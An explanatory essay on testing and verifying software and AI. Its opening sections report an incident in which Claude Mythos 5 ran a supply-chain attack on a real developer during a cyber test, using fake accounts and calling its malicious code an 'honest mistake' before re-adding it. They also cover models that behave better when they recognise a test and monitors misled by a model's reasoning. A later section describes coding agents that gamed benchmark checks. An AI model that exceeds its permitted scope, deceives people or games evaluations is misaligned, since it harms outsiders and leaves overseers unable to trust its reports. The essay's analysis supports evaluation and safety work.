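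AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), models took 19 actions on the real internet that the test did not permit. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

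In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code, emailed the developer to urge approval, and created several fake accounts to add pressure. This is called a supply-chain attack because it aims to reach the target through software the target installs.

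An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. The developer never approved the change, and the run ended when the model used up its text allowance. AISI (2026) found the incident caused no real-world harm.

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which recognised tests correctly, Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test.

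### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI to test whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the developer was real. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the record of a model's work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary, while a simulator with no internet access produced the responses of websites and tools.

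Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They separately asked it about the situation, and about four additions were enough for it to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

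Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

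### Why newer models attacked less

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a similar attack on an outsider was possible. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
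| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos 5. They also flagged the exercise much more often as a possible test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of Mythos 5's answers identified an alignment test, and a much larger share of the newer models' answers did.

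According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. The reasons the models gave fit Anthropic's explanation. When the newer models held back, they mostly wrote in their reasoning that the attack was harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to obtain an email account. But a model that behaves well only when tested could write the same reasons, and the researchers had no way to verify them.

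The replays give some support to AISI's explanation. After reading the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that Opus 5.5's better behaviour might be partly due to its suspicion that it was in an alignment test, since models that suspected this generally did not attack. Both explanations may be partly right. The drop from 60% to 1% or less is strong evidence that the newer models behave better in tests like these, but much weaker evidence about how they behave on tasks they take to be real.

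GPT-6 Astra's result may be wrong in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning described its tools' responses as fabricated, so it might attack less on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

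### Why more tests do not remove the bias

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but in the other 10% it behaves as it does in real use. The expected failure rate in testing is then

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%

More tests give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% failure rate under test, but they don't bring the estimate closer to the 1% rate in use. If the model recognises every test, it will pass them all, and the rule of three will put an ever tighter bound on the failure rate under test rather than the rate in use. Similarly, running Volkswagen's cars on the rollers another thousand times would not have revealed their emissions on the road.

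Evaluators could try to discard the tests the model recognised. In this example, the remaining tenth would give the right answer. In practice, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests it fails to recognise may be unusual in other ways.

### Realistic tests, monitoring and looking inside

Testing a model on real requests is the nearest equivalent to driving the car on the road. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described one way to do this, in which a new model writes the next reply in past conversations that have had identifying details removed. Real users wrote the prompts, so little about them suggests a test. This is harder for agents, because they need something to act on. AISI's July test gave the model access to the real internet, which no simulation can fully match, but this also let the model reach real people. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default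 in its cyber tests.

Simulated environments can also reveal more than their builders expect. In April 2026, AISI reported on an AI agent running in one of its sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model. The agent had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, even though AISI had already taken some countermeasures.

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of realism, because the tasks are real. Car regulators took this lesson from the Volkswagen case, and since 2017 the European Union has required new types of car to pass emissions tests on the road as well as on rollers. AI companies can search the records of what their models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside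 systems, but missed a fourth because it had overlooked some transcripts with internet access. A second search covered 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Many of the transcripts came from tests and training, so the results show that searches on this scale are possible but are weaker evidence of how models behave with customers.

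A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed one of Mythos 5's earlier attacks, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate. Monitoring also usually finds a failure only after it has happened, which is of little use if the first failure is catastrophic.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's recognition of a test by adjusting its activations while it runs. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to its code more often in tests than in real use. With its activations adjusted, the model wrote code as it did in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They derived the adjustment from a copy of the model made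 before this training, so they did not need to know in advance how its behaviour would change.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) combined this kind of adjustment with edits to the prompts. Across several small models and 200 prompts that they readily recognised as tests, the combination changed behaviour in about 71% of cases on average. Neither experiment shows that the method works on the largest models, and adjusting activations may affect more than a model's recognition of a test. But a similar experiment on Anthropic's newer models, using AISI's 100 scenarios, could help explain their low attack rates. If the models still rarely attacked once they no longer suspected a test, better training would be the likelier explanation.

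## Exhaustive search

The methods so far test only a sample of inputs, so they depend on the sample resembling real use. If a program has few enough possible inputs, engineers can test all of them and avoid this dependence. A program cannot pass such a test and misbehave later if its output depends only on its input, because every later input has already been tested.

People also search for programs by generating candidates until one passes a check. The reliability of this search depends on the check.

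### Trying every input

A function that takes one 32-bit integer has 2^32 possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. Testing all of them at ten million per second takes about seven minutes. This can be worthwhile even for a function as simple as absolute value, which removes a minus sign. The lowest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648 and the highest is 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart. Java's absolute-value function returns it unchanged, as a negative number. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of including that input.

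A 64-bit integer has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A routine that adds two 32-bit integers also takes 64 bits of input, so testing it exhaustively would take just as long. A million computers could finish in about five hours, but each additional bit of input doubles the work.

### Model checking

Many programs, such as those that run a lift or a bank's servers, react to events for as long as they are switched on, and whether they work can depend on the order of the events. Engineers check such systems by searching their states. A state consists of the value of every variable and the point that each part of the program has reached.

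A model checker is a program that automates this search. It starts from the initial state and works out every state the system could reach in one step, then every state it could reach from those, recording the states it has already checked. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the system can never reach a forbidden state.

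Suppose two programs each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, so it should end at 2. Each program reads the counter, then writes back the value it read plus 1. These four steps can happen in six orders. In four of them, both programs read 0 before either writes, and the counter ends at 1. Ordinary tests can easily miss this because on a real machine one program usually finishes before the other starts.

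Exhaustive search is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of programs. Each of these programs is always at one of three points: before reading, between reading and writing, or after writing. Two programs have 9 combinations of points, ten have 59,049, and a hundred have about 5 × 10^47, even without counting the values they have read. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion. Engineers often respond by checking a simplified description of the design, but someone must still show that the code matches the description.

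### Covering many states at once

Symbolic methods describe a set of states with a formula instead of listing them. The formula "x is even" covers about two billion 32-bit integers. If a program adds 2 to x, a symbolic checker can prove in one calculation that x is still even, instead of checking each of the two billion values separately.

Another approach uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. Engineers represent each bit of the design by a variable and write a formula that is true exactly when some run of, say, twenty steps ends in a forbidden state. The solver tries values for a few variables and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the cause and never tries that combination again. If the cause involves only 3 of 64 bits, the solver has ruled out 2^61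 possibilities at once. To cover runs of every length, engineers add an argument by induction, like the one for insertion sort. A solver can still take impractically long on some formulas.

*BOOM RISC-V Out-of-Order Core* (2026), an unsigned results page, describes a test on an open-source processor core with 187,000 lines of design code. The testers planted a three-line bug that made the processor hang if an exception and a wrongly predicted branch arrived in the same clock cycle. Simulation never triggered the bug, but a solver produced an example of the hang in 17 seconds. Finding a planted bug is weaker evidence than finding an unknown one, because the testers knew which property it would break.

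Intel relied on such methods for a commercial product. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel checked the part of the processor that carries out computations. This part implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which a processor breaks down a program's instructions. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, about 10^48, and simulation could cover almost none of them. The full chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second in simulation, compared with 2.66 billion once it was built. All the simulation that Intel ran on a large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of running time on the real chip.

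The team used symbolic simulation, which feeds symbols into the simulated circuit instead of zeros and ones, so one run covers a whole set of values. They ran some ordinary tests early on but dropped coverage-driven testing entirely. The work took about twenty person-years, roughly the same as a normal testing effort or slightly more. Because the design kept changing, the team reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

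Three bugs in this part of the processor reached manufactured chips, the fewest for any major part of the design. One escaped because the specification omitted a condition, and another because the team had not yet verified the logic involved. In the third case, the circuit correctly followed an internal protocol that was wrong. So none of the three violated a property that the team had specified and finished checking. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), formal verification of this part has been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

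Intel's success also depended on engineers who understood the circuit. Symbolic simulation alone could handle most execution units, but engineers had to write invariants by hand for control logic in which different parts affect one another. Plain enumeration needs no such knowledge, so it can work on a network with few enough inputs.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers scored each possible manoeuvre in each situation in advance and stored the scores in a two-gigabyte table, which was too large for practical flight hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, totalling 2.4 megabytes, to approximate the table. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) explains that there is one network for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine intervals of time until the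 aircraft lose vertical separation.

Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. A typical safety property requires the network to recommend a strong left turn when another aircraft is close and in a certain position, even if the previous instruction was a weak right. Many researchers have tested their verifiers on these networks, usually ones that analyse the calculations inside each layer. One such verifier took 1.7 hours to check a single property.

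Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, found a much simpler way. They put a rounding step in front of the network that moves each input to the nearest value used in the table. The table has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each speed, so the network can only ever receive

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

different inputs. Jia and Rinard ran all of them on one processor core. This took 0.38 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 50 units and 0.87 seconds for one with seven layers of 100. With the outputs recorded, checking any number of safety properties only requires looking them up.

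The answers are exact because the check runs the network itself on every input it can receive. This doesn't require knowing what the weights mean. Many verifiers save time by ignoring the rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so they occasionally give wrong answers. Jia and Rinard's check includes these errors, provided that the aircraft does arithmetic in the same way as the computer used for the check.

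ReluVal, an existing verifier, took 171 seconds to check the strong-left property on the larger network. Only 60 of the rounded inputs were relevant to that property, and running the network on them took 0.002 seconds. But ReluVal was solving a harder problem, since it had to cover all the values between the rounded inputs.

The guarantee applies only to the network with its rounding step. The 41 directions are 9 degrees apart, so the network gives the same advice for two aircraft several degrees apart if their directions round to the same value. Jia and Rinard point to earlier simulations in which this kind of rounding still gave effective advice. They also had to train their own networks, because regulations kept the original training data private.

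A correct instruction in each situation doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because each manoeuvre changes the situation in which the next instruction is given. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checks the whole sequence of instructions. It rounds the positions and motion of the aircraft and searches backwards from collisions to find situations that could lead to them. The early prototype failed this check.

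### Images and prompts

Enumeration becomes impractical for inputs much smaller than a photograph. A 28-by-28 greyscale image, a common size for pictures of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images. Even if every pixel is limited to black or white, there are still about 10^236.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. At a million prompts a second, trying every three-token prompt would take 32 years, and trying every four-token prompt would take 3.2 million years. Most of these prompts would be nonsense, but testers can't simply skip them, since attackers have used nonsense strings to get past models' safeguards. There is also no obvious way to round a prompt, because changing one word can reverse its meaning.

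Researchers can use solvers to check many of a network's inputs at once, or look for a short proof based on what its weights do. Unlike enumeration, both approaches require reasoning about the inside of the network.

### Searching for a program

A superoptimiser is a program that looks for the shortest or fastest code for a given task. The first one, which Massalin described in 1987, went through sequences of machine instructions in order of length and ran each on test inputs. With a hundred possible instructions, there are ten billion sequences of length five, so the method suits only very short code.

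Suppose the task is to double a number, and the tests check that 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4. The program x + x passes, but so does x × x. Adding a test with 3 would rule out x × x, but other wrong programs would still pass. If x is a 32-bit integer, the searcher can try all 4.3 billion inputs to determine whether a program is correct. Later superoptimisers often use a solver to prove that the new code always gives the same result as the old.

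Evolutionary search can handle longer programs. It keeps a collection of candidates, changes them, scores the results, and continues from those that score best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write the changes, and it has improved some of Google's production code beyond what experts had designed.

Gradient descent also searches through possible weights, evaluating them by their error on the training examples. Weights that fit those examples well get a good score regardless of how the model behaves on other inputs.

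### The database that did not store its data

An AI agent that writes code can exploit a weak check in ways that a random search is unlikely to find. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) used such agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents repeatedly redesigned the store, and an automatic evaluator measured its speed and checked that each request returned the value last saved under that key.

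After about twelve rounds without progress, the store suddenly became about six times faster. A human reviewer was surprised and read the code. The benchmark used a fixed formula to generate each value from the key and a small starting number called a seed, and the agent had worked this out. The agent's store kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value for each request. Every answer was correct, so the store passed the checks, but it would have been useless to anyone who wanted to save their own data.

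One of the team's example specifications calls for 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, but allows only 8 gigabytes of memory. With this trick, the seeds would take only 4 gigabytes, so everything would fit in memory and the store would hardly need the much slower disk.

In another run, an agent left out the hash function, the calculation that normally spreads keys across a store's memory. The benchmark's keys were consecutive whole numbers, so the store could use them directly as positions. With most real keys, such as words, it would have returned wrong answers without warning. Liu and colleagues recommend generating values from hidden random numbers and shuffling the keys. They also added a second agent that inspects the code for such tricks and writes new tests to catch them.

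*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to two causes. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and the test data was predictable in a way that real data is not. The paper argues that a proof can't correct either mistake, because a proof takes the requirements and the assumptions about the outside world as given. That is right, but attempting a proof would have helped if the specification had said that values could be any 100 bytes. There are 2^800 such values and only 2^128 possible seeds, so no proof that the seeds were enough could have succeeded.

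### Searching against a full specification

Lao and Trummer (2026), in *GenDB-V*, also had agents write database software, but accepted only candidates with a proof of correctness. For each query, written in the standard database language SQL, a specification defines the permitted answers for every valid database. For a query that counts the readings above a chosen number k, for example, the agents had to prove that their code returns the right count for every possible table of readings and every allowed k, or reports the specified error if the count is too large. A separate program translated the queries into specifications, which the agents could not edit.

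The agents were otherwise free to invent their own designs. Because proofs take a lot of work, they first built and timed designs without them, then wrote a proof only for the fastest. They produced proved code for all 28 types of query in two benchmarks. Bespoke OLAP, whose database code is also written by AI but checked only by tests, gave incorrect answers on 16 of the same 28. Lao and Trummer's earlier system, described in *Demonstrating GenDB* (2026), relied on fuzzing and on comparing its answers with those of an existing database.

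Proof did not stop the agents from exploiting the benchmark, because the specification covered correctness and not speed. In Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), the database researcher Thomas Neumann reports that some of the code assumed each record would be where the benchmark's data generator places it, such as customer number k in row k − 1. The code checked each guess and switched to a very slow method if the guess was wrong. Its answers were therefore always correct, but Neumann warns that deleting a single record could make it extremely slow. Lao replied that the observations were correct and that this kind of guess was unfair.

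*GenDB-V* describes a partial remedy, in which agents build databases that make their own code slow and then revise the code. Lao and Trummer tested the code before and after revision on those databases and on 29 others they had created separately. The original code was very slow in 79% of runs on the first group and 24% on the second. The revised code was faster in total than both established database systems they compared it with. This is good evidence of improvement, but it comes from a sample of databases, whereas the proof of correctness covers all of them.

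Agents have also searched for programs that meet much narrower specifications. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents have repeatedly made faster. After each change, a proof must still show that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. Lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, though other programs were faster. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the proved property, so the developers need benchmarks as well as the proof.

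Neural networks are usually trained on examples, without a full specification. The ACAS Xu networks are an exception, since the table contains the intended scores for every rounded input. Even so, Jia and Rinard's larger network chose the same instruction as the table in only 98.5% of cases, leaving about 12,600 disagreements. Gradient descent reduces the average error without checking that the final weights give the right answer for every input, whereas GenDB-V rejects any code that its verifier can't prove correct for every database. Enumeration identifies every disagreement, so engineers could store the right answers for those cases in a small table beside the network.

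## Proofs about conventional software and their gaps

A proof can cover far more inputs than a computer could try, as the insertion-sort argument does for lists of every length. Engineers have written such proofs for an operating system kernel, a compiler and several databases. Other people have spent years looking for bugs in the verified software and have found some, mostly in places the proofs did not cover.

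### Proving a binary search correct

Programmers usually begin a proof by writing a contract for each routine. The contract consists of a precondition, which must be true when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) traces this way of writing specifications to Tony Hoare's work in 1969.

Binary search looks for a number x in a sorted list, a, of n numbers. It compares x with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain x, and repeats:

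```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2        # rounded down
    if a[mid] == x: return mid
    if a[mid] < x:  low = mid + 1
    else:           high = mid - 1
return "absent"
```

The precondition is that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition is that the routine returns a position containing x if x is in the list, and "absent" otherwise. The loop invariant is that if x is in the list, it lies between positions low and high.

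The invariant holds at the start, because low and high enclose the whole list. Suppose it holds at the start of a round and a[mid] is less than x. Since the list is in ascending order, everything before mid is less than x too, so x can only come after mid, and moving low to mid + 1 preserves the invariant. The case where a[mid] is greater than x works the same way, with high moving to mid - 1. If the loop ends without finding x, low has passed high, so no positions remain and x is absent. The loop must end because each round discards at least the element at mid.

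This relies on mid lying between low and high. The average of two whole numbers, rounded down, always does, but the sum used to compute it may be too large for a 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion, their sum wraps round to −1,594,967,296. Then mid is −797,483,648, and the program tries to read an element before the start of the list. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a correctness proof for a routine that uses this sum. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that his version had contained the bug for about nine years. The bug appears only in lists of about a billion elements or more.

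Writing the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the overflow. A verifier that used 32-bit arithmetic would have rejected the original line. In C, the language standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in one version of the standard. A proof about C code must show that the program avoids all of them.

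Computers now check most program proofs. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a small component called the kernel checks every step to determine whether the proof is valid. Verifiers such as Dafny need less guidance. The programmer writes contracts and invariants into the code, and a solver tries to complete the proof.

### Systems built together with their proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, according to Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*. By the team's own count at the time, the proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took about two.

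seL4's main theorem establishes functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does exactly what the specification describes. Some versions also have proofs that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Security proofs show that the kernel can stop one program from changing another's data, blocking its access to resources or reading its secrets, if the permissions are set up correctly.

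seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

| Subject | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines (on Arm processors) are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into a proper initial state |
| Hardware | The processor meets its specification and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly |
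| Virtual memory | The team identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Other devices | None of them overwrites the kernel's memory directly |
| Information leaks | The machine model includes every channel through which secrets could leak |
| Logic and prover | The logic is consistent and the prover checked the proof correctly |

The team knows that the assumption about leaks is false. The model leaves out timing, which attacks such as Spectre exploit, so the confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the model.

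The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since 2009. That code is now about 10,000 lines long. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code. This is the project's own record, but many people have used and tested seL4 in that time.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. Yang and colleagues, who had not developed CompCert, tested it and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

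In CompCert, they found six such bugs in the front end, which had no proof at that time. One made the compiler treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction containing a number too large to encode, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. They found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, where optimisation takes place and where all the other compilers had bugs, after about six years of processor time.

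Later tests found cases in which CompCert's back end stopped with an internal error, according to a developer's reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. The theorem applies only when the compiler produces code, so these errors don't contradict it, and even a compiler that always stopped with an error would satisfy it.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, which have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or servers crash. The researchers found 16 bugs:

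| Location | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Shim layer (code connecting the proved part to the network and disk) | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Protocols for keeping the servers consistent | 0 |

The protocols are the hardest part to get right. Four established systems without such proofs had 12 protocol bugs reported in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the established systems are much larger and have far more users. They attribute the absence of protocol bugs in the proved systems to redundancy. Proved code can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it.

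A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof assumes. In the broad sense, this includes the specification, the model of the environment, the tools and the unproved code. These fail in different ways, and engineers need different methods to find the mistakes in each.

### Wrong assumptions about the environment

Verdi's server read each request with one call to the operating system, on the assumption that the call would return the whole request. The call sometimes returned only the first part, and the server crashed. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data.

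Another Verdi crash happened in code generated from the proved program. A function called itself once for each entry that a lagging server had missed. The proof did not account for memory use, and the function ran out of memory when the lagging server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

A similar gap became known in 2026 in SP1 Hypercube, a Succinct Labs product that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly on a processor with the open RISC-V design. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 RISC-V instructions in Lean. The standard RISC-V tests then exposed a fault in one of them, as *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes.

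The JALR instruction adds two numbers, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 omitted the second step and required the sum to be a multiple of four. If the sum is 1,001, a correct processor jumps to 1,000, but SP1 crashed. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, so it did not apply to 1,001.

The bug couldn't make SP1 certify a false result, the kind of error the proofs were meant to exclude, but an attacker might have used it to stop the system from working. Succinct has fixed the bug.

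The gap is wider when a proof is about a separate model of the program instead of its code. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original paper on the protocol etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. Engineers can reduce the risk of a mismatch by translating the code into a model mechanically, or by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

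### Faulty tools and unproved code

IronFleet's build program sent each file to Dafny and read the verifier's report. When the solver behind Dafny crashed, the report gave the number of errors found, which could be zero, followed by a note about the crash. The build program stopped reading before the note, so it could report any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The crash was easy to trigger because IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, which prevented the solver from starting. The mistake was in the software around the verifier, not in the part that reasons about proofs.

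Engineers can test a verifier by giving it false statements. Regehr and Livinskii did this in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*. They tested Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve what a function does. They generated random functions, changed each one slightly, and ran both versions. If the results differed but Alive2 accepted the change as valid, they had found a bug in Alive2.

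A recent example of a fault below the proof comes from lean-zip, an AI-written compression program with a Lean proof that decompression restores the original data, up to a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a researcher removed the documentation and theorems, hiding the proofs so that a Claude agent would not give up in advance, and told the agent to attack the code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105.8 million runs.

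The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, as the midpoint sum does in binary search. The program can then write far past the end of the reserved space. A 156-byte file is enough to trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

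A second bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader didn't check the size stated in a file before trying to reserve that much memory, so a tiny file could crash the program.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive. Claude's assessment credited it to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any program written in the language. The compression theorem doesn't fully explain the result, because it covers files that lean-zip itself compressed, while attackers send malformed ones.

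### Specifications that are too weak

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this protection, the proof still succeeded. In a banking system, this gap could let a payment go through twice. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include the requirement. Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking code in this way, because if the proof still succeeds, the specification may be missing something.

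A specification is vacuous if it holds without constraining the program. This often happens because its hypotheses can never all be true. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. The system received the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean accepts a proof of 51 or any other answer.

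SP1 contained a vacuous theorem as well. After the JALR bug, another researcher used an AI agent to audit the other theorems. Because of a copying mistake, the theorem about the SLTI instruction required the same value to be both 0 and 1. Lean accepted the proof, though it established nothing about the instruction. SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone corrected the mistake.

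The audit also found theorems that compared instructions for loading two or four bytes with the specification for loading one. These proofs were unfinished, and completing them would have verified the wrong behaviour. Gunton counts complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions in the announcement.

Tools can catch some of these mistakes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic checks for vacuity to work published in 2001 and notes that they are now standard in commercial model checkers. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a simple vacuity check for Lean. The check replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The developers added the check after finding such a contradiction in a theorem that had passed an earlier review.

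Sometimes the specification is missing altogether. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a tool converts it to Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs:

| Problem set | Accepted by the verifier | Has any postcondition | Postcondition refers to a separate specification |
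| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For most of these programs, Dafny proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about the answers. The programs included examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumed these when checking the proof and tested them only when the program ran. On HumanEval, 92.6% of the attempts passed the basic tests, so most of the programs were probably correct, but the proofs added little evidence of that.

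The last column somewhat exaggerates the problem because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a postcondition written directly into the program can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The middle column, which doesn't have this weakness, shows that at least 89% of the accepted programs had no postcondition of any kind.

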